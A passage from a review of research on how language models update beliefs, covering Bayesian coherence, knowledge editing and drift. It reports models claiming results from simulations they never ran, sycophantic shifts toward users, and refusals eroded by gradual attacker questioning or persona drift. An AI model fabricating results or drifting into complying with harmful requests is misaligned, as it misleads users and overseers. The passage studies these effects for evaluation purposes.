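More coherent probabilities weren't always better calibrated. On a set of common-sense questions, using five such answers raised Llama's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and how often it is right) from 0.127 to 0.197. Accuracy rose from 50% to 78%, but this only restored the accuracy lost to the repeated-answer format, since the model also scored 78% when it answered each question once. Combining the five answers with the extra training gave a calibration error of 0.067, against 0.107 for single answers. Kim and colleagues say the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient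 for Bayesian inference, and warn that their method stabilises false beliefs as readily as true ones.

### Coherent updates from a bad starting point

A model can update correctly and still be wrong because its prior was wrong. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, March 2025) used coin flips to separate errors in the prior from errors in updating. Across 50 wordings of the question, every model tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling the models how biased the coin was helped little, and those without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% regardless of the stated bias. Showing the models flips worked better. Their estimates improved markedly after three flips, though some error remained even after 100.

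The exact Bayesian answer is simple here. If the prior is worth *a* heads and *b* tails already seen, then after k heads in n flips

probability of heads next = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

An open-minded reasoner might start with a = b = 1, and a heads-biased one with a = 14 and b = 6. Suppose both watch a coin that lands heads a fifth of the time:

| Flips seen | Heads | Open-minded reasoner | Heads-biased reasoner |
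|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Both reasoners update exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, but after ten flips the biased one still expects heads more often than tails. Enough evidence corrects a prior like this one, but a prior of exactly zero never changes. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of their models' errors to poor priors. A coherence test won't reveal that a starting credence is wrong, so evaluators need to score it separately, for instance with the Brier score.

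This also helps explain why the two studies differ on the effect of model size. Among the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that larger models came no closer to the coin's true bias, and that the 12-billion-parameter version was often worse. Imran and colleagues found that the coefficient rose from 0.505 for the small Pythia model they list to 0.681 for the large one. Larger models can become more consistent with their own probabilities without those probabilities becoming more accurate.

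### The order of the evidence

Bayes' theorem combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplication, so their order should not affect the final credence. Language models often fail this test. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, describes their sensitivity to the order of examples as a direct violation of a requirement for Bayesian predictors.

Gupta and colleagues estimated how quickly old evidence loses its influence. They multiplied *a* and *b* by a discount factor before adding each new flip, and found the factor that best fit each model. A factor of 1 would weight every flip equally. The best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. The factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a flip ten places back counted 28% as much as the latest. It was 0.47 for the version trained to follow instructions, so the same flip counted less than 0.1% as much as the latest.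 Instruction training lowered the factor in two of the three pairs of models and raised it in the third.

This may be rational. Halfway through the 100 flips, the experimenters switched the coin from 75% heads to 25%, and a reasoner who thinks a coin might change should give more weight to recent flips. Similarly, the clinic's assistant should trust today's report of the closing time over last year's. An order-invariance test is fair only when the order carries no information, as with several lab results from one blood sample.

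A model might also update wrongly for each particular order of the evidence and still be right on average across orders. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites work by Chlon and colleagues that reached this conclusion about language models. Suppose the coding assistant sees one result with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another with a ratio of 1/4. These cancel out, so its credence should stay at 0.2. If it gives the earlier result only half its proper weight in log odds, it ends at 0.11 when the favourable result comes first and at 0.33 when it comes second. Averaging the two final log odds gives the correct value, which corresponds to a credence of 0.2.

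The order of the evidence matters less when a developer has all of it on file, because the developer can present it to the model in several orders and average the answers, though this takes more compute. In a live conversation, the model sees the evidence in only one order, and the user may act on a credence that is half or nearly twice what it should be.

### Comparing models with the exact answer

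Filbry and colleagues built a task in which the right credence is known at every step. Each of its invented worlds has eight types of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives a starting probability for each type and the chances of every experimental result. It then chooses experiments and updates its credences to identify a hidden protein. They also used 20 Questions, comparing the model's credences with those implied by its own judgments of how well each answer fits each animal.

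The first tests used five open models that had to give their probabilities without reasoning beforehand. None updated accurately in either task. On average, the probability they assigned to the right answer was eventually more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. In the protein task, newer models often picked the right type but put too much or too little probability on it.

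With reasoning, however, three newer models came close to the exact answer in the simple protein task, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, did as well as the ideal Bayesian throughout. In 20 Questions, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Its remaining lapses, and those of the other reasoning models, are harder to judge in this task because the benchmark comes from the model's own answers.

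In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer, so a good approximation requires a simulation. Models that could not run code identified this need but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

This is good evidence that recent models can do the arithmetic of updating, but weaker evidence about how they update in ordinary conversation, where nobody tells them how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. A model could pass the protein task and still greatly overestimate how reliable a news story or a user's recollection is.

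Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, someone could sell it bets on both for 1.10 and pay out only 1, a guaranteed loss for the model known as a Dutch book. They asked three models for related probabilities in separate chats. For almost every combination of model and consistency rule, more than half of the 30 scenarios contained an inconsistency of this general kind. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma.

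For the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, Imran and colleagues measured priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate runs. Some of the incoherence they found may therefore come from differences between runs rather than from how a model updates within one conversation. Inconsistency between runs is still a problem for a product that starts each session afresh, because its users may get incompatible probabilities on different days.

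### Training models to update this way

Developers can also train a model to imitate a Bayesian. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, made small models' degrees of belief more coherent by training them on text the models had generated. A more recent method, which Qiu and colleagues call Bayesian teaching, trains a model on the choices of a program that follows Bayes' theorem exactly.

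*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models from that work. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. One copy of Gemma-2 9B trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, and another on the flights the user actually preferred.

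The copy trained on the program agreed with it 84% of the time, and the copy trained on true answers did so 69% of the time. The original model was near the chance rate of one in three. This comparison is biased toward the first copy because it measures agreement with that copy's own teacher. The first copy's errors were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the option the program ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the other copy. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either copy.

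Training on the program's recommendations works better than training on the correct answers, even though the program is sometimes wrong. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the model has had no chance to learn. The program's recommendation depends only on evidence the model has also seen, so it shows how to respond to that evidence.

The choice of teacher still needs care, because a student can have a low validation loss without updating well. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), the students trained on another language model's dialogues had the lowest validation losses, meaning that they predicted their teacher best. But that teacher, the most predictable one available, succeeded within ten turns in only 7.8% of episodes of a film-recommendation task.

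### Stated probabilities and beliefs

All these tests need a number for the model's credence, and different ways of measuring it can give different results. Imran and colleagues calculated it from the model's word probabilities. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o rated how confident a piece of reasoning sounded. On small samples, its scores correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters.

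The wording of the question also affects the measured error. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) calculated what each model's credence should be from its own prior and likelihoods, then measured the typical error in the credence the model gave. Claude Haiku 4.5's error was 0.27 when it was asked for a probability directly and 0.50 when it was asked how many times out of ten it would call the claim true. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.42. A developer could therefore seem to have improved a model's updating just by rewording the question.

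A model may also not act on the probabilities it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests models' stated beliefs against their decisions and finds that the beliefs shift with the framing of the task. It points out that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability, so incoherence alone doesn't show that the stated probabilities misreport the model's beliefs.

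The opposite mismatch is also possible. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the model's internal state moved to a different object while its answers stayed consistent with one another, a test of the answers alone would miss the change.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the user's preferences from their models' internal activations. In the copy trained on true answers, the activations contained more information about those preferences than its recommendations reflected. Testing only its behaviour would therefore have underestimated what it had learned, although an evaluator who cares about the recommendations may reasonably score only those.

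Atwell and colleagues take a similar practical view, treating stated probabilities as commitments that users rely on and making no claim about what lies behind them. This is enough for judging advice, but evaluating an agent that acts on its own also requires checking its actions.

### When a user disagrees

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answer to a question with two possible answers, and the user objects. The size of the right update depends on how much more likely the user is to object when the answer is wrong:

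| User | Chance of objecting if the answer is right | Chance of objecting if it is wrong | New credence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Informed amateur | 10% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Someone who challenges everything | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |

The model should change its answer for the specialist, keep it with less confidence for the amateur, and ignore the habitual challenger. If it starts out 90% confident in its answer, it should switch only if the objection is more than nine times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Repeating the objection should add little, because someone who was mistaken the first time will probably repeat the mistake. A new argument or a source the model can check is new evidence, so it may justify a further change.

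Many experiments on sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer after an objection. Atwell and colleagues argue that such counts can't distinguish flattery from a rational response to evidence. This is true even when the original answer was correct. An experimenter who objects to every correct answer provides no information about which answers are right, but a model that assumes the objection comes from an ordinary user has some reason to lower its credence. The model makes a mistake if it lowers its credence more than that user's reliability warrants.

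Atwell and colleagues separated the two effects by asking six models for a probability when the prompt contained no opinion, the opinion of a person with a common first name, or that same opinion presented as the user's own. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given country. They treat any movement towards the user beyond the movement towards the named person as sycophancy.

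All six models shifted further when the user held the opinion than when the named person did. The extra shift was small for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 52%. For Llama 3.2 1B, it would move 50% to 76%. The named person's opinion alone would move GPT-4o-mini from 50% to 58%, so most of its total shift wasn't specific to the user. These changes in probability don't show how often a model would abandon a correct answer.

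The comparison works best when the user and the named person are equally well informed, which seems a reasonable assumption for these tasks. But a user who corrects a model about their own job or symptoms usually knows more than a stranger, so their correction deserves the extra weight.

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether sycophancy moves models further from the Bayesian answer. It increased the error when a model's credence was already too high and generally reduced it when the credence was too low. This is mostly arithmetic, since raising a credence that is already too high must increase the error. Their Bayesian answer leaves out the opinion and uses only the other evidence in the prompt, so this measure can count a justified response to an informed person as an error. The comparison between the user and the named person largely avoids this problem.

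They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 600 cases in which its own probabilities had come closest to Bayes' theorem. The extra shift towards the user, compared with the named person, fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds. This was largely because the trained model gave much more weight to a stranger's opinion. Its shift towards the named person rose from about zero to 0.66, while its total shift towards a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

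## What should change when a model's weights are updated

A weight update is harder to score than an in-context one, because the same weights produce every answer the model gives. Suppose a clinic trains its assistant on the sentence "the clinic closes at five". The assistant should then stop offering appointments at half past five, but still give the same hours for the pharmacy next door. Before an evaluator can score this update, someone has to decide which answers should change and which should stay the same.

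### Criteria for one edited fact

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing particular facts in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. Researchers usually test whether the edited model gives the new answer, whether it handles rewordings, whether it can reason from the new fact, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give the example of an edit about the husband of the photographer Grete Stern:

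| Criterion | Test question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the target | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalisation to rewordings | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalisation to consequences | In which country was Grete Stern's husband born? | Whichever country the model already gives for Coppola |
| No change elsewhere (locality) | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859, as before |

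Yang and colleagues call success on the target "reliability", which is narrower than the reliability of an update policy over many streams of experience. They don't test consequences, so the question about the husband's birthplace is only an illustration.

The clock tower is an easy test of locality because it has nothing to do with Stern. Questions about other people's spouses are a harder test, since training the model on Stern's marriage could make it answer "Horacio Coppola" too often.

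Some answers don't fit any row of the table. If the model previously held that Stern never married, the edit should raise its credence that she had children, but it's hard to say by how much.

### When new information contradicts old

Philosophers call this problem belief revision. The classical account is the AGM theory of 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. As Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, a reasoner's beliefs must stay logically consistent. The reasoner can simply add information unrelated to its existing beliefs. If new information contradicts old beliefs, the reasoner should give up some of the old ones, choosing those that explain the least and carry the least information.

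Suppose the assistant believes that the clinic's website says the clinic closes at six and that the website is always right. It then learns that the clinic closes at five. It can't keep both old beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which one to drop. Trust in the website supports many other beliefs, such as the clinic's address and holiday hours, so the theory seems to favour doubting that the website says six. But if the assistant read the page a minute ago, it has little reason to doubt that.

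According to Hase and colleagues, no single theory of which beliefs to give up is generally accepted. The AGM theory of belief revision also represents only full belief, so an assistant following it can't compromise by trusting a website slightly less. Bayesian theories allow this, and Hase and colleagues use them as their standard.

### Why the task is underspecified

Hase and colleagues argue that even an ideal Bayesian often couldn't work out the right result of a knowledge edit, because researchers leave out information needed to determine it. Four of the twelve problems they list show this most directly.

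The right response to evidence depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. If the apple is the last unseen object in the world, and every raven so far was black, it proves the claim. If billions of objects remain unseen, it is very weak evidence. Two models with different beliefs about the number of objects could therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. An evaluator who gets a surprising answer after an edit should check the model's background beliefs before concluding that the edit was at fault. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had checked these beliefs.

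An edit can also be compatible with many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it's often unclear which world that is. Even with a simple edit, such as that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, a model still has to guess the new address.

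A typical edit pairs a prompt, "The Space Needle is in", with a new ending, "London", and includes no source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard this might conclude that the tower had moved, that London had built a copy, or that the speaker was wrong. In conversation, a model can give a specialist's correction more weight than a stranger's, but a bare training pair has no speaker to assess. Evaluators also rarely specify whether the model should accept every edit or resist false ones.

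The fourth problem is complete corrigibility, where a model accepts any edit its developers make. Developers have reason to test this on extreme cases, because a method that works on minor facts may fail when a central belief needs correcting. But the consequences of changing a central belief are the hardest to list. For example, if developers edit a model to believe that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can grade the edited model without deciding whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

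These problems are worse when an update replaces a true statement with a false one, as in most of the benchmarks that Hase and colleagues reviewed, because someone has to imagine a world in which the false statement holds. A developer who corrects a clinic's closing time can check any doubtful consequence with the clinic. Even true corrections can have uncertain consequences, though. If biologists find that a new species is a vertebrate, a model should change its credence that the animal is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

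*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) supplies the missing context with several paragraphs describing a world in which the new claim is true. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the writer can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. An evaluator can then grade the edit, but only because the writer has already decided what follows from the claim.

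### An artificial world with exact answers

Hase and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by building an artificial world. They took names and properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties depend on others, so that where people studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens in which some sentences were false, but the true version of each fact was the most common. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

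The right answers came from a Bayesian model that counts sentences:

probability of a university = (1 + sentences naming it) / (number of universities + all sentences about where this person studied)

The Bayesian model predicts the person's occupation by multiplying the probability that they attended each university by the share of its students who have that occupation, then adding up the results. It treats an edit as many new sentences, such as 1,000.

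Suppose a woman attended one of two universities, and nine sentences support the first and none support the second. The probability that she attended the second is 1/11. An edit that counts as 1,000 sentences supporting the second raises it to 1,001/1,011, or 0.99. If 10% of the first university's students became politicians and 70% of the second's did, the probability that she is a politician should rise from 0.15 to 0.69.

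Hase and colleagues edited the language model using low-rank adaptation. These are the results for edits that should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question:

| Question after the edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Probability error before | Probability error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
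| The edited property for another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent property for another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits succeeded on their targets and barely affected other subjects, but the model almost never inferred what followed from the new facts. In one case, it learned that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University but still gave her most likely occupation as Hollywood producer instead of politician.

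The model was tiny by current standards and apparently hadn't learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean. Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better. The Bayesian target is also questionable, because its formula for Coates's occupation depends only on where she studied and ignores sentences that state her occupation directly. Someone who had read several such sentences might reasonably keep believing them after learning that she had studied elsewhere.

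### Later tests of edited facts

Larger, pretrained models also struggle to use edited facts. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a November preprint, Shi (2026) edited facts in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and then asked questions that required a second step. For example, a model that has learned that someone is now a citizen of Japan should be able to name the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. But after ordinary fine-tuning, they answered only 30% of the two-step questions correctly without writing out their reasoning. A fairer standard than a perfect score is the 51% to 54% they got on the same questions with their original facts.

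Shi traces the failure to the model's middle layers, which hold the representation of the country that the model uses to take the second step. Fine-tuning changed the model's answer but left this representation about as far from the new country's as before. A training method that changes the representation directly raised two-step accuracy to between 62% and 71%, so the failure isn't inherent in weight updates.

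Additional training in reasoning helped less. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that puts each new fact into a story and trains the model on questions that combine the fact with older knowledge. When Shi trained models on self-written questions of this kind, accuracy on two-step questions was 34% to 38%.

Ordinary fine-tuning also did badly on locality. Shi's models kept only 26% to 42% of their correct answers about the same property for other subjects, compared with 65% to 83% of their correct answers to unrelated questions. Tests that use only unrelated questions would have missed much of this damage.

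Even success on the target depends on how evaluators measure it. Many earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, and cut off its output at the length of that answer. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama-2-7b-chat answer normally, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. One edited model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen but then kept repeating the name.

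### Repeated edits

A method that handles one edit may fail after many. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out that small unintended changes can accumulate and later edits can overwrite earlier ones. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, average success was about 10%. A fine-tuning method did best, at 40.5%. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, preserved all the unrelated answers tested but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time. Locality scores, like measures of forgetting, are therefore of little use without a success score.

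The usual criteria can also miss damage to a skill. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on unedited facts. With a cautious form of low-rank adaptation, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 62.75%. But when it had to answer from a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

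This was a stress test, because every question came with all three documents. The model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so checking that would have given an evaluator some warning. The result still matters for any system that learns both in context and through its weights, because training on new facts can impair its judgment of what it reads later. In three of Anand's five combinations of model and method, MMLU scores fell to chance while the success rate for edits remained at 100%.

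### Training compared with context

A developer can often put new information in the context instead of editing the weights. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 506,035 questions and answers from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. ROME and MEMIT, which edit the weights thought to hold a fact, failed within a few hundred edits.

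Retrieval, which added the two most relevant stored facts to the model's input, was nearly perfect on the edited questions and scored 79% on rewordings. It barely helped with questions that combined two new facts, partly because it found both facts only 10% of the time. Its scores on rewordings of older facts also fell as the store grew, even though the store still held every record. Low-rank adaptation did better than the specialised editing methods but got worse as updates accumulated. Blending the adapter's weights after each batch largely prevented this.

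In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash information in context with fine-tuning it on the same information. One dataset described fictional celebrities (for example, Daphne Barrington directed a certain film), and the model had to pick the name that matched a description. Its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning and near perfect with the whole dataset in context. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories. When the data contained only one fact about a category, having the data in context helped very little.

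An evaluator can build a baseline without listing every consequence of a new fact. They can put the fact in the original model's context, ask a wide range of questions, and check how many of the resulting changes in its answers also appear in the trained model's answers. The baseline will contain mistakes, but it shows which inferences the original model could already draw.

Fine-tuning can also do better than this baseline. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out rewordings of the data and inferences from it, then included these in the training. The fine-tuned model often outperformed the one with the data in context. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) helps interpret such results. Under its assumptions, if all the examples fit in the context and the model retains them, fine-tuning can add at most the information in that context that the model was failing to use.

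The form of the training data matters too. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on questions with answers gave the highest overall accuracy, while fine-tuning on plain text gave only marginal gains. Fine-tuning on a news item can also make a model worse at using the same item when it appears in context, according to *New News* (2025).

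Slocum and colleagues tested how well a model's new beliefs withstand challenge. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, for example that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, through either a persuasive system prompt or fine-tuning on 40,000 varied documents. With both methods, the model used most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven. When another model argued against the claims, the prompted model often abandoned them, while the fine-tuned model usually defended all but the most implausible.

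That robustness isn't always desirable, since the other model was right about the cakes. Evaluators should test an update with both good and bad arguments, because only good ones should change what the model learned.

### Updates to behaviour

Slocum and colleagues didn't test normative beliefs, and it's less clear how to score an update that changes how a system behaves. Suppose the clinic trains its assistant on 50 examples in which it declines to interpret a blood test. An evaluator can still check that it declines those requests, declines rewordings of them, and still gives the opening hours. But no fact about the world determines whether it should also decline to interpret an X-ray report. It should if the clinic made the change because only doctors may interpret results, but not if the reason was errors in the laboratory's files, and the 50 examples could be identical in both cases.

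The clinic can settle this before training by sorting sample requests into those the assistant should decline, those it should answer, and those where either response is acceptable. It should include requests that don't involve test results, since narrow training can change unrelated behaviour. The evaluator can then score the update much like a factual edit. The score measures how well the update carried out the clinic's decision, not whether the decision was right, so an update would still get full marks for following a rule that kept urgent information from patients.

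A new tone is harder to score because it comes in degrees. If the clinic trains the assistant to be brief, its staff may disagree about whether a warning about chest pain should also get shorter. Averaging their views could make things worse, because if half want one line and half want ten, a target of five or six might satisfy nobody. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to averaging people's credences about what follows from a fact when their judgments split into two camps.

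## Drift and how to tell it from learning

The clinic can score a planned update against its list of answers that should change. An assistant that keeps learning also changes in ways nobody planned, and these changes can add up over hundreds of updates. Drift is cumulative change in a system's beliefs or behaviour that neither the evidence nor the stated norms warrant. To establish drift, an evaluator has to show that the system has changed and that nothing justified the change.

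### Four things that look like drift

Sometimes a system becomes wrong because the world has changed. A frozen assistant that says a clinic closes at six becomes wrong when the clinic changes its hours. Engineers often call this drift too, but the problem is that the assistant failed to learn.

The users may also have changed. If a coding assistant refuses 10% of requests in January and 5% in June, users may be sending it fewer risky ones. An evaluator can check by giving the January and June versions the same set of requests.

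Forgetting sometimes accompanies drift, but the two need different tests. A model that has become too permissive may recognise a dangerous request as well as it did before and comply anyway, so a test of its skills would show no loss.

Warranted learning is the hardest kind of change to distinguish from drift, because it also changes a system's answers permanently. When the change is to a belief, an evaluator can remove the evidence and check whether the change still occurs. For example, an assistant that says "five" because it has read the clinic's new notice should go back to "six" when the notice is removed from its input. If it still says "five", something other than the notice changed its answer.

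### An assistant that grows more permissive

With behaviour, the evaluator also needs a standard. Suppose a security firm gives its staff a coding assistant that learns from use. The staff break into clients' systems with permission, so they often need code that the assistant was trained to refuse. After six months it refuses them far less. Here are two ways this could have happened, measured on fixed test requests:

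| Share of requests refused | At release | Assistant A, six months later | Assistant B, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified staff with an authorised test | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Anyone else | 90% | 89% | 35% |

If only verified staff use the assistant, the firm's logs look the same for both assistants. Whether either assistant has drifted depends on what the firm wants. If its written rule is to help verified staff and refuse everyone else, A has learned and B has drifted. If the rule is never to write attack code, both have drifted. If the firm has no rule and judges by outcomes, B may look fine as long as outsiders can't reach it. An evaluator concerned with reliability would ask whether the same update policy would have made the assistant just as permissive if its users had been lying about their jobs.

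Telling drift from learning requires choosing a standard. Defining drift as any change from the released version would avoid that choice, but it would count A's improvement as drift, and only a system that never learned anything would be free of drift.

### Random steps and steps in one direction

Drift can be undirected, with each update as likely to push a score up as down, or directed, with the updates tending to push it the same way. Suppose each update moves a safety score by 0.5 points. If the steps are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of their number:

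undirected: 0.5 × √100 = 5 points after 100 updates

directed: 0.5 × 100 = 50 points after 100 updates

At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, 100 updates take about three weeks.

A slight bias is hard to spot early. If 55% of the steps go down and 45% go up, the score falls by an average of 0.05 points per update. After 100 updates the expected fall is 5 points, which chance alone could easily produce. After 900 updates, or about six months, it is 45 points, while chance alone would typically produce 15. An evaluator who can't wait that long can look for a cause that would keep pushing in the same direction, such as the reward that made Composer ask more and more clarifying questions.

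A system can drift in a consistent direction without anyone steering it. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish unintended change under ordinary use from deliberate manipulation. Their example of manipulation is an attacker who sends a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken a system's refusals.

### Measuring drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for assessing deployed language systems, propose a simple measure for comparing two versions:

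drift = share of fixed test requests whose outcome differs between the versions

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose the clinic tests its assistant on 200 requests. The new version answers eight that the old one declined and declines four that the old one answered. Outcomes changed on 12 of the 200 requests, so the measure is 6%, although the refusal rate fell by only two percentage points. Because a model's responses vary between runs, the clinic should also run the old version twice to see how many outcomes differ by chance.

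Abbas and colleagues stress that a value above zero isn't a failure in itself, since the new outcomes may be better. The evaluator can use it to identify which requests to inspect. They also note that the measure doesn't detect changes in content. If one version gives the clinic's closing time as five and the next gives it as six, both count as answering.

Other measures are based on the content of answers. *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating conversations with consistent characters, asks a model the same questions at intervals. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance from the embedding of the first answer. This can detect a changed opinion that the outcome measure would miss. But "we close at five" and "we close at six" may have very similar embeddings, so an evaluator still has to check facts one by one.

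After a weight update, a model may still refuse everything it used to and yet be closer to losing that behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measure this with a score called VISAGE. They make copies of the model, shift the weights of each by varying amounts in random directions, and record how often attacks get the copies to comply with harmful requests. Then

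VISAGE = average of (100% − attack success rate) over the altered copies

drift = VISAGE of the original model − VISAGE of the updated model

According to earlier work, a model's refusals collapse suddenly once its weights leave a safe region. A falling VISAGE score can therefore warn that a model is near the edge of that region. Calculating the score during training takes a lot of computation because it requires safety tests on many altered copies of the model, and the score covers only the behaviour that those tests measure.

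### Long conversations and long reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after an activity that filled their context. In one experiment, pairs of models debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. In another, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control. Geng and colleagues also tested actions by giving the models tasks in which each option implied a position. These are the shares of positions that changed:

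| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, the second model's stated views changed early, but its actions kept changing as the conversation continued. A short test of opinions would have missed part of the effect.

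Not all of this is drift. Someone who changes their mind about a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument has learned something, and the experiment didn't measure how good the arguments were. Some of the changes may have been towards caution, since Claude often refused the risky requests and tended to convince its partner that they were harmful.

The reading experiment included a test close to removing the evidence. Geng and colleagues masked the 10 to 200 sentences most similar in meaning to each survey question and had the models read the rest. On a subset of texts and questions, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases after the conservative texts and in 53% to 83% after the progressive ones. This suggests that the model absorbed a general outlook rather than responding to particular facts. The result isn't conclusive because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, their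 method measures similarity rather than relevance, and a book's argument can bear on gun control without mentioning guns.

A model's character can shift as well as its opinions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that Llama-2-70B's assigned personality changed significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks such changes inside three open models. Its axis is the difference between a model's average internal activations when acting as an ordinary assistant and when playing other roles. Other AI systems played the user in 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical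 discussions about AI.

Distance along this axis is only a rough guide to harm. Models that had moved further from the assistant end were more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon were about as far from that end as models playing an angel, and they gave more harmful answers.

The user's latest message strongly predicted the model's position on the axis but only weakly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Much of the apparent drift may therefore be a response to the current subject. If so, changing the subject might bring the model most of the way back.

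Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, also found change that didn't keep accumulating. They gave three open models strict instructions, such as to write exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, followed by requests that increasingly conflicted with them. They also had models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shops and airlines. At each turn they measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word differed from those of GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation. They then fitted a line:

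change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

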